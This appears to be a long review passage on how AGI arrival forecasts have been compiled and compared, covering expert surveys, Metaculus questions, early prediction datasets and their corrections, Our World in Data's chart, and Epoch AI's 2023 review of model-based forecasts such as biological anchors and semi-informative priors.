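# Reviews and dashboards that compile AGI timeline forecasts

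## What kinds of forecast do these compilations bring together?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers, companies and forecasting websites have been forecasting its arrival for years, and their dates differ. Forecasts available in early 2026 included 2033 from a forecasting site, both 2047 and 2116 from one survey of AI researchers, and two to five years from company leaders. Different people made these forecasts in different years, often about different events.

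A small literature compiling and comparing AGI timeline forecasts has developed since the early 2010s. It includes reviews, charts, tables and dashboards. Compilers have to decide which forecasts to include, whether they concern the same thing, and how to compare a chief executive's remark with a probability curve.

### Four kinds of source

In an expert survey, many specialists answer the same question. The survey that compilers use most had 2,778 respondents and is reported in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). A compiler can take a single date from the answers, or a range of dates with probabilities.

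Forecasting platforms and markets run continuously. On Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities, and the site combines them into a community forecast that changes as people revise their estimates. On Manifold, traders bet play money, and the market price serves as the forecast.

Grace and colleagues distinguish model-based forecasts, which come from a calculation, from judgment-based forecasts, which rest on opinion and need no explicit model. The best-known model, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" (2020), estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and projects when that computation will be affordable. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) reports its central estimate as a 50% chance by 2050. A reader who disagrees with one of the inputs to such a model can change it and see how the date changes, which isn't possible with a survey answer.

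Statements by individuals are the least precise forecasts in these compilations. Some include numbers. In 2022, Cotra published a personal update that moved her median ten years earlier, so a compilation can list both her model and her personal forecast. Many others are a single sentence in an interview. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the leaders of AI companies expect AGI in two to five years. Its summary table lists them under a 25% chance by 2026 and notes that their definition is unclear. The compiler had to use judgment to make that conversion, because "two to five years" doesn't include a probability.

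### Median dates, quantiles and curves

Forecasts from most of these sources end up as points on a cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that AGI has arrived by each year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2100. The year at which the curve reaches a given percentage is a quantile, so this forecaster's 10% quantile is 2030 and the 50% quantile, or median, is 2040. The probability that AGI arrives between those two years is 40% (50% minus 10%). The remaining 20% is the probability that it arrives after 2100 or never.

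That leftover 20% is one reason compilers prefer medians to averages. The median stays at 2040 however late the dates in that 20% are, while the average depends on those dates and is undefined if some of the 20% means "never".

When 1,741 people had entered forecasts, the community forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) had a 25% quantile of November 2027, a median of July 2032 and a 75% quantile of December 2041, with a 1.4% probability on dates after 2199. The upper quartile is more than nine years after the median, while the lower quartile is less than five years before it. Quoting only "2032" leaves out this spread. Summary figures also differ from site to site. Manifold's market of the same name, which copies the Metaculus criteria, displays an expected year (2036 in one snapshot) instead of a median. When a distribution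 has a long late tail, its expected year tends to be later than its median, so the two sites' figures can differ even if their forecasters agree completely.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost every recent compilation relies on the 2023 round. The results of the 2024 round were not yet out in October 2025, when Katja Grace, who leads the survey, published AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The journal paper on the 2023 round appeared that month, so a citation to "Grace et al., 2025" refers to opinions people held in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

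For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. The team first ran a pilot that offered payment to about a thousand people and none to about a thousand others, then offered everybody $50. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk in particular. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would come. That eases the worry about activists filling in the form, but it also means that most of the answers are fairly quick guesses by people whose expertise is in building AI, not forecasting, a limit that Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

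To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each respondent a random selection of questions. For human-level AI there were two versions:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team collected 1,714 forecasts for it.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) comes when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. This version drew 774 forecasts.

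Both versions included instructions for respondents to leave out aspects of work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The team also varied how it asked for the date. It gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities, asking in how many years they would give HLMI a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. It gave the other half fixed years, asking how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. People with a settled curve in mind would give answers that fit the same curve either way, but the fixed-probabilities group reached 50% after 17 years, or about 2040, and the fixed-years group after 34 years, or about 2057. Our World in Data reports that in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, the same change of wording moved the 50% date from 2050 to 2070.

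To turn the answers into one forecast, analysts fit a continuous distribution to each response and then aggregate the distributions, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points, then averages all the curves year by year, combining both question wordings. Every gamma curve starts from zero at the time of the survey and eventually climbs to 100%, so a respondent who thinks that HLMI may never arrive can only be counted as someone who expects it very late.

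The survey's date of 2047 is the median of the combined curve, the year when the respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%. Compilations that call it "the median estimate" might lead a reader to think it is the date of the middle respondent. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by some year at 90%, 30% and 30%, the average is 50%, so that year becomes the combined median even though two of the three think HLMI will probably not have arrived by then.

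For HLMI the combined curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For FAOL it reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116.

### The Metaculus general AI question

Metaculus has the opposite problem to a survey. Somebody must eventually declare its question settled, so the definition has to consist of things that an observer can check. The general AI question, open since August 2020, requires a single system that can do all of the following, in the wording that Manifold copied:

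- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to unmask the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when it has suitable robotic hardware and written instructions;
- average at least 90% on a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many academic subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
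- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each.

The system must also be unified, so a bundle of specialised programs would not count. It must be able, for instance, to report aloud on its progress while it builds the car. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, its developers credibly state that it meets the conditions, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority that it does, whichever happens first. The date that counts is when the system was first described publicly. HLMI does not require public disclosure, so a machine that a laboratory kept secret would satisfy the survey's definition but leave the Metaculus question open.

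The question's terms have also changed slightly, though its title has not. In March 2026, the copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* listed only a 90% average as the requirement for the academic dataset, and no longer 75% in every subject. The median forecast at that time was September 2032.

80,000 Hours finds four such tests both too strict and too loose as a measure of general intelligence. The robotics condition could delay the question's resolution even after AI can do most remote office work. But none of the four requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both objections seem right, and they shift the date in opposite directions, so a compiler cannot correct for them by adding or subtracting a few years.

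Metaculus also has an older, easier question about the first "weakly general" AI system, which a user named Anthony opened in January 2020. It has no robotics condition, and it uses an ordinary Turing test. According to the technology news site The Decoder, this means the machine only has to pass as human to someone who isn't trying to expose it. The other requirements include a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learning to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In late October 2025, the site showed 17 October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the general one. These dates are more than five and a half years apart, so "the Metaculus AGI date" is ambiguous unless the question is named.

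### Why two "AGI dates" may not be comparable

The 69-year gap between HLMI in 2047 and FAOL in 2116 is harder to explain. In all three published rounds, the forecast for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI, and in 2022 it was 104 years later. But an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, and FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI or earlier.

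Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. The versions were randomly assigned, so the two groups should hold much the same views, and the difference must come from the questions. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but suggest two possibilities. Only the HLMI version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That exercise very likely made their forecasts later. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people still working in jobs such as the priesthood, or may not have thought very carefully.

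The FAOL question was about feasibility, and respondents were told to disregard adoption, so the time needed for deployment does not explain the later date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Its methods chapter also wrongly attributes to the survey an easier definition of HLMI, carrying out most human professions as well as a typical human, which comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

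The size of the gap also depends on the probability level. The two curves are ten years apart at the 10% level (2027 and 2037) and 69 years apart at the 50% level. A compilation that reports only median dates shows the larger of these two gaps, and one that reports only HLMI dates doesn't show the gap at all.

Two phrasings of nearly the same idea can produce answers that differ this much within one survey, so forecasts based on different definitions should be compared with even more caution. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use, from doing most economically valuable work to automating AI research itself. The meaning of HLMI also varies between surveys. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, it stood for *human-level* machine intelligence and required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while AI Impacts requires every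 task. Cotra's model forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. A system might have that effect without being general, and a general system might exist for years before having it, so a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no large economic change before 2045 can both come true.

### Pooled estimates, tables, reviews and dashboards

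Compilers have handled these forecasts in four main ways. One is to pool several forecasts into a single estimate using a formula, as the research group Epoch AI did in its 2023 literature review. Pooling gives the reader a single curve, but it requires treating the forecasts' definitions as similar enough to combine.

Some compilations list each source separately. 80,000 Hours uses a table with rows for company leaders, published researchers, Metaculus forecasters and two sets of "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on political questions). Each row gives a date, a definition, strengths and weaknesses. The dates are for a 25% chance, so the table lists the AI Impacts survey as "~2032", while most other compilations give 2047 from the same forecast curve. Our World in Data uses a chart, with a separate line for each of 812 surveyed experts beside the Metaculus forecast and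 Cotra's scenarios.

A narrative review compares forecasts in prose. Sarma and colleagues discuss surveys, markets and models in turn, report the findings from each, and do not endorse any date.

A live dashboard takes current figures from sites such as Metaculus and Manifold and updates whenever they change. It is the most up to date of the four, but each figure is only as recent as its source. A market price from this morning can appear next to results from a survey that AI Impacts repeats at intervals of a year or more.

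## What did the first compilations of AI predictions find?

One of the first compilations was a spreadsheet of 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for them. Of the 257, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed those dates to find out whether the people who make such predictions have any skill at it.

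Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. Research on expert judgment has found that experts do well when they perform a task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the date of AI makes a single guess about a machine that has never existed, and may wait decades for the answer. Many predictors had also reasoned that AI would arrive once computers matched some measure of the brain's processing power. Armstrong and Sotala point out that this reasoning holds only if AI needs no new ideas, which those predictors had rarely tried to show.

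### Turning a sentence into a year

Armstrong reduced every prediction to one year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median member's answer. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about something short of human-level AI or well beyond it, because both kinds were rare and about equally common. A phrase like "within thirty years" can mean a range, with its midpoint 15 years away, or a deadline 30 years away, so he read extracts from the sources to judge which was meant.

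In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong released the spreadsheet with and without his own dates, and invited readers to choose their criteria first and then produce their own dates. The list included his 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he said he no longer stood by.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is the most thorough rechecking. It records up to two years for each statement: the latest year at which the speaker implied that AI was still less likely than not, and the earliest year at which the speaker implied that it was more likely than not. "In about 2045" is recorded as 2045 for both, while "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" is recorded as 2050 for the first and nothing for the second. This avoids one oddity of the midpoint rule, which could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. But it also has the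 odd result that someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000.

The team also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and survey results that Wang and Potter had entered as single predictions. It dropped repeat predictions by the same person within ten years; the mathematician I. J. Good, for instance, published dates in 1962, 1965 and 1970. After a few additions, the dataset contained 65 predictions.

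| Version of the data | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's dates, original 95 predictions | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's dates, after AI Impacts' edits | 2030 | 2046 |
| AI Impacts' dates, AI still less likely than not | 2033 | 2067 |
| AI Impacts' dates, AI more likely than not | 2037 | 2067 |

The median moved by at most seven years, even though the dataset had lost almost a third of its entries and the team had reinterpreted the rest. The mean moved by 27 years. One person had predicted AI in 3012, and in a set of 65 predictions, that one shifts the mean by about 15 years.

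### Did experts differ from everyone else?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and saw no sign that experts added anything. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

The spreadsheet had eight columns for how each person had reached the prediction, but none for whether the person was an expert. One of the eight, "expert authority", was evidently mistaken for a list of experts. A non-expert who relied on what experts think could get that label, while an AI researcher who gave reasons or used a model did not. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Good each appeared in both groups. Since the 62 "experts" and 33 "non-experts" were both mixed groups, it is not surprising that they looked alike.

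AI Impacts' own grouping of forecasters shows clear differences. For statements made since 2000, the median date at which AI becomes more likely than not is 2033 among researchers working specifically on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2030 among futurists and 2101 among everybody else. The groups are small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. The differences also don't show that anyone has forecasting skill, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. AGI researchers' early dates could reflect inside knowledge, or only the optimism that brought them into the field.

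### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about such predictions. One is the "Maes–Garreau law", according to which people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it. If the theory were right, older people should also give shorter forecasts, but AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how far off they thought AI was.

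The other theory is that people always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for the prediction to be proved wrong during their career. The authors did find a cluster here, with 21 of the 62 predictions in one group and 13 of the 33 in the other, or 36% overall, falling 16 to 25 years ahead. They called the pattern among the supposed experts "weak evidence", which seems fair, since nearly two thirds of all the predictions fell outside that range.

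After Grace found the error, Armstrong recounted the predictions using AI Impacts' data and groups, and 36% fell between 10 and 25 years ahead. The earlier count had the same share in a narrower band, so the cluster now looks weaker, although the different way of dating statements may explain part of the change. In the recount, the share was 54% for AGI researchers, 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for the rest.

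In the 2012 paper, the 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed much like the full set in how many years away they put AI. Armstrong and Sotala also took this as a sign that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why the inference is wrong. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failures are mostly short predictions, even though the predictions were the same lengths each time. If the failures do resemble the full set, later predictions must have been shorter than earlier ones.

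AI Impacts found that statements from before and after 2000 predicted that AI would arrive in a similar number of years, with differences small enough to be chance. This could mean that people ignore progress in the field and always name a comfortable distance, but some reasonable beliefs about AI would produce the same pattern. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, will always put the 50% date about 23 years ahead.

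### Who ended up in the collections?

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the 65 remaining predictions in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He found that 46 of them, about 70%, came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close-knit circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (He counts the remainder as 29, which must be a slip for 19.) MIRI had links to two of these sources. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the futurist circle, and MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. People who knew the machine-learning community better might have found quite different predictions.

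Muehlhauser also checked the original sources of some famous predictions and found several less reliable than their reputation. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has other serious errors. Darrach is among the predictors in the MIRI dataset.

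People who volunteer predictions in public may also differ from people who answer a survey. When AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people, about half of the surveys gave later dates and the others roughly matched. The team estimates that the typical difference is around a decade, but warns that this is only a ballpark figure. The contrast is sharper in the early years. The median statement in the dataset put AI 30 years away, and all six statements from before 1980 put it closer than that. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. The idea that early AI researchers in general expected quick success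 comes largely from the few who made public predictions.

Adding surveys made the collection much larger. AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* (2015) gives a total of about 1,300 public predictions, with medians mostly between 2030 and 2055 for those made since 2000. But 888 of the predictions came from a single online poll, and only 65 came from outside surveys. According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, the futurist Bruce Klein ran this poll in 2007, asking when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. The respondents were "friends" about whom nothing else is known. AI Impacts compared medians survey by survey, so the poll's size didn't give it extra weight. All six surveys that asked for the date by which human-level AI was 50% likely had medians between 2040 and 2050.

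Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give 1,300 as the number of predictions "as of 2018", but AI Impacts had collected them by 2015 and did not add later ones. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys themselves, beginning with Michie's. They report that every survey's overall date was later than 2030 and that most fell between 2035 and 2050, though in surveys from 2016 onwards most fell between 2040 and 2070.

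Michie's survey is an exception to the statement about 2030. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that had grown to 20 surveys by January 2024, gives that survey's median as 50 years, or 2022. The rest of the list mostly fits the pattern, but the surveys differ greatly. They range from about ten AI experts whom the economist Robin Hanson questioned informally to 1,714 answers from machine-learning researchers, and their definitions range from passing the Turing test to doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The later dates since 2016 could therefore reflect changes in whom the surveyors asked and what they asked, as well as changes of opinion.

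*Timeline of AI timelines*, an unfinished web page started by a contributor named Sebastian, lists predictions in chronological order, from Alan Turing's in 1950 to one by Elon Musk in November 2023. It is useful for looking up who predicted what and when, but the years in its prediction column aren't comparable, because they correspond to different probabilities. For a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the column gives 2026, the year by which non-experts saw a 10% chance of human-level AI, and 2109, the year by which AI experts saw a 90% chance. At the 50% level, the two groups differed by 22 years (2039 for non-experts and 2061 for experts), not the 83 years the column might suggest.

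The page also lists a remark by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The one-line entry leaves out a qualification that Muehlhauser found in the same passage, where Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services.

### Putting arguments beside the surveys

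By 2021, compilers could draw on detailed reports as well as opinions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarised them in *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* (2021). Three of his sources gave probabilities for 2036, for 2055 or 2060, and for 2100: the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, Cotra's model, and a report by Tom Davidson. Davidson asked what one would predict knowing only how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded.

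| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2016 survey) | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's model | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson's report | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Karnofsky gives no formula for deriving the last row from the first three. Those three rows average 57% for 2100 and about 38% for 2060 (using Cotra's figure for 2055), so he evidently gave Davidson's report less weight. He treats that report as evidence about how sceptical one should be at the outset, rather than as a forecast comparable to the others. He uses work on economic history similarly, including a projection of past growth that implies an economic explosion between 2043 and 2065.

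Karnofsky acknowledges that Open Philanthropy produced many of the reports. Outside specialists had reviewed most of them, but review could not make them independent of each other. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside critique written for a challenge run by the organisation Training for Good, found his probabilities reasonable in light of the reports. It checked his summary but left open whether the reports themselves are right.

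Karnofsky concluded that no expert consensus contradicted or supported his estimates. The subject had no established field of specialists. He thought it unwise to rely on AI researchers alone, and compared this to asking solar-power or oil companies to forecast climate change. In his view, they know part of the picture, but forecasting is a different activity from building the technology. He accepted the criticism that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but replied that AI might arrive before a proper field existed, and that publishing the arguments was the best way to attract people who could refute them.

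### Our World in Data's chart

In late 2022 Our World in Data put hundreds of individual forecasts of human-level AI on one chart, which it published in February 2023. Most came from three surveys. The newest was the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which contacted 4,271 researchers and received complete answers on human-level AI from 356. The others were a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and a 2018 survey by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Gruetzemacher's team asked about several levels of automation, and Our World in Data used the answers about AI that can do 99% of paid human tasks, which it judged closest to the other two surveys.

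According to the article, the chart shows the forecasts of 1,128 people: 812 surveyed experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra. (The usual respondent counts for the three surveys, 356, 296 and 164, add up to 816, and the article doesn't explain the difference.) The 315 forecasters share a single community forecast, which had a median of 2040 at the time.

Each expert's line marks the year by which that person gave human-level AI a 50% chance. Respondents in the fixed-years groups did not name such a year. Charlie Giattino, who worked at Our World in Data and co-authored the 2019 survey, calculated the individual dates from the survey data.

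Our World in Data does not explain why it computed no pooled date, but its comments on the chart suggest that it wanted the individual lines to show how much the experts disagreed. In the 2022 survey, half of the experts gave a date before 2061 and 90% gave one within the next hundred years, while a few thought human-level AI would never exist. A single date would hide this disagreement, and would have to combine answers to questions about different things. The chart does not show how unsure each person was, because it plots only the 50% dates. In the 2019 survey, for example, the average forecast gave a 10% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance only by 2105. Our World in Data acknowledges this limitation in a footnote and proposes adding higher levels, such as 80%, in future.

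One of the article's two conclusions is that experts disagree with each other and are individually uncertain, so AI might come very late or leave little time to prepare. The chart supports this directly.

The other is that most people who study the question see at least an even chance of transformative AI within 50 years. This is based on more than half of the surveyed experts giving a 50% date no later than some point in the 2060s. There is no pooled date, but the count combines three surveys and weights each respondent equally, so the largest survey has the most influence. The result may not hold for each survey separately. AI Impacts lists 2074 as the 50% date in Gruetzemacher's survey, which is just over 50 years from the article's publication. The count also shows only what these experts believed. The article warns that people who know a technology well are often poor at forecasting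 it, and gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that man would not fly for 50 years and flew two years later.

The article also warns that definitions "differ very much" between the studies, and notes that the system Cotra had in mind would change the world far more than one that merely satisfied the Metaculus question. Yet its second conclusion, which is about transformative AI, doesn't account for the difference in definitions. The experts had given dates for machines that can do all or nearly all human tasks. Such machines could plausibly transform the world, and the article gives reasons to think they would, but none of the three surveys asked when that would happen.

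## Which forecasts did Epoch AI's 2023 review collect, and what did they say?

In January 2023, a few weeks before Our World in Data published its chart, Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI published a literature review of ten forecasts. Five of the forecasts come from explicit models and only one comes from a survey, whereas most of the lines on Our World in Data's chart come from surveys. Issue *#7* of Future Matters, a newsletter on long-term risks, called the review the best existing summary of what was known about AI timelines.

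The review aimed to gather the influential estimates in one place and briefly describe how they were made, to summarise the probabilities in each, and to show how much Epoch AI's staff trusted each one.

### What the review includes

The review included only forecasts that had a fairly detailed explanation and were easy to express as probabilities. Forecasts by individuals also had to be explicit and influential. The review left out Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast because he had explained it less fully. It also left out David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, the growth projection that Karnofsky had used, because it contains no explicit forecast of AI.

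The review then separated model-based from judgment-based forecasts because they roughly correspond to different stages of forming an opinion. A model helps someone form a prior, the probability they start from, while a judgment is closer to a posterior, the probability they hold after weighing everything else they know. A forecaster may already have read a model, discounted it and added other considerations, so averaging the two would count the model twice.

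Epoch AI also divided the models into two types. Inside-view models use detailed data on factors such as computing power and algorithms, while outside-view models use base rates and broad history. The table gives the review's figures for all ten forecasts. Where a source gave no probability for a year in the table, Epoch AI read it off a fitted curve.

| Forecast | Type | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
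|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Model, inside view | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Model, inside view | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | Model, outside view | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Model, outside view | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Insights-based model | Model, outside view | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Metaculus (October 2022) | Judgment | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
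| Cotra's personal update | Judgment | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | Judgment | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Karnofsky | Judgment | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

### Biological anchors

To estimate how much computation a transformative AI system would need, Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount is enough to produce general intelligence. The computation that went into "training" a brain can be counted in several ways, which give very different totals. Cotra used six of them, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight, as Epoch AI explains in an illustrated guide to the model. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

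| Anchor | Basis for the amount of computation | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized processing power, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-sized processing power, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
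| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. For comparison, Google trained its PaLM language model, published in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some of these totals required major simplifications. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. The lifetime calculation gave about 10²⁷, which looked too low because it implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used enough computation to be transformative. Cotra raised the figure tenfold and gave the lifetime anchor the smallest weight.

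The other half of the model estimates how much computation developers can afford. Cotra assumed that algorithms would need half as much computation every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. Cotra also capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and assumed that prices would level off after a millionfold improvement. If the computation algorithms need halves every two and a half years, the three trends add up to 1.3 doublings a year, so effective computation multiplies by about 2.5 each year until the limits begin to matter.

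Cotra considered the largest source of uncertainty to be the horizon length, which is roughly how much data a system must process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This could be one sentence for a system that answers true-or-false questions, or years of decisions for one that runs a company. The long-horizon anchor requires 100,000 times as much computation as the short-horizon one, a difference of about 13 years at 2.5-fold growth a year. An error in the growth rate can matter more because it compounds every year.

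The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI arriving by very early dates, because it left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it probably underestimated the chance by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then. When she released the report as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

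One commenter on the draft thought everyone should start from some version of Cotra's model, rather than treat it as just another model to average with others. People who thought data was the real bottleneck, for example, could put their own estimates of data collection into it. On this view, listing the model alongside four alternatives misses what is useful about it.

### The other inside-view model: copying a brain

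The whole brain emulation model estimates when people could simulate an entire human brain in detail. Its author divided the task into four parts: sufficient computing hardware, a project with the money to pay for it, scans of high enough resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working simulation. Each part has a distribution of dates based on historical data and the author's guesses. In each of many runs, a computer draws a date for each part and takes the latest of the four as the arrival date.

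The model treats the four parts as independent, though better scanners would very likely help neuroscience too. If each part had an 84% chance of being ready by some year, the chance that all four were ready would be about 50% if they were independent and 84% if they always arrived together. So for a given set of guesses about the individual parts, the model's dates are probably too late if the parts help each other along.

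Developers could build transformative AI without copying a brain, so even a perfect forecast of brain emulation would not be a forecast of transformative AI. Epoch AI suggests reading the brain emulation forecast as a sort of latest date for transformative AI, in case machine learning fails or progresses very slowly. It adds that this reading also has a problem, because anyone who already had transformative AI would have less reason to fund brain emulation.

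### Three outside-view models

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson treated AI research to date as a series of failed attempts to build AGI and calculated how likely the next attempts are to succeed. Davidson defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. If each year from 1956, when the field of AI began, to 2020 counts as one failed attempt, the chance of success is 1/67 in 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036.

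But before any attempts, when *n* is zero, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success, which is too high for AI researchers' first year of trying to build AGI. Davidson used more general rules that allow a lower starting probability. If the starting chance is 1 in 100, the same 65 failures imply about a 9% chance of success by 2036. His central estimate, according to his abstract, was about 8%, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

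Those choices include the starting date and what counts as an attempt, which could be a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work or a given increase in computation. The first-trial probability is the hardest to defend. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, objected that there was no clear-cut first trial, so its probability could not be used to estimate the chances of later ones. The objection is fair if the result is meant to describe how research works. It is weaker given Davidson's purpose, which was to work out what someone should believe before looking at the details, because that person needs some initial probability.

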